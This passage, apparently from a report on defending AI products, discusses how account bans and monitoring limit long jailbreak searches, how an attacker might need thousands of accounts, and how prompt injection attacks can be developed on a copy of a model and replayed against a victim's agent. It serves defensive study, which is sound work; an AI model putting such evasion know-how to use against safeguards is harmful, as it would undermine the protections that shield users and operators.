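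Account bans make such a long search harder, but UK AISI ran its attack on accounts that were exempt from them. If a company closed each account after 100 blocked messages, and half of the 660,000 queries were blocked, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts, and opening that many might attract attention. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring for patterns across many interactions. A smaller experiment by Jain and colleagues also suggests that tracking past interactions helps. When the defender had a memory of earlier rounds, breaches fell from 31 to 17 in 54 contests, and they fell to 8 when the attacker had instructions written for that setting.

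These limits protect less well against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to practice on the victim's agent. They can open an account with the same product, or run a copy if the model is public. Two-thirds of the successful attacks in *Adaptive Adversaries* worked again when replayed on the same model, so an attacker could find a working prompt elsewhere and send the victim only that.
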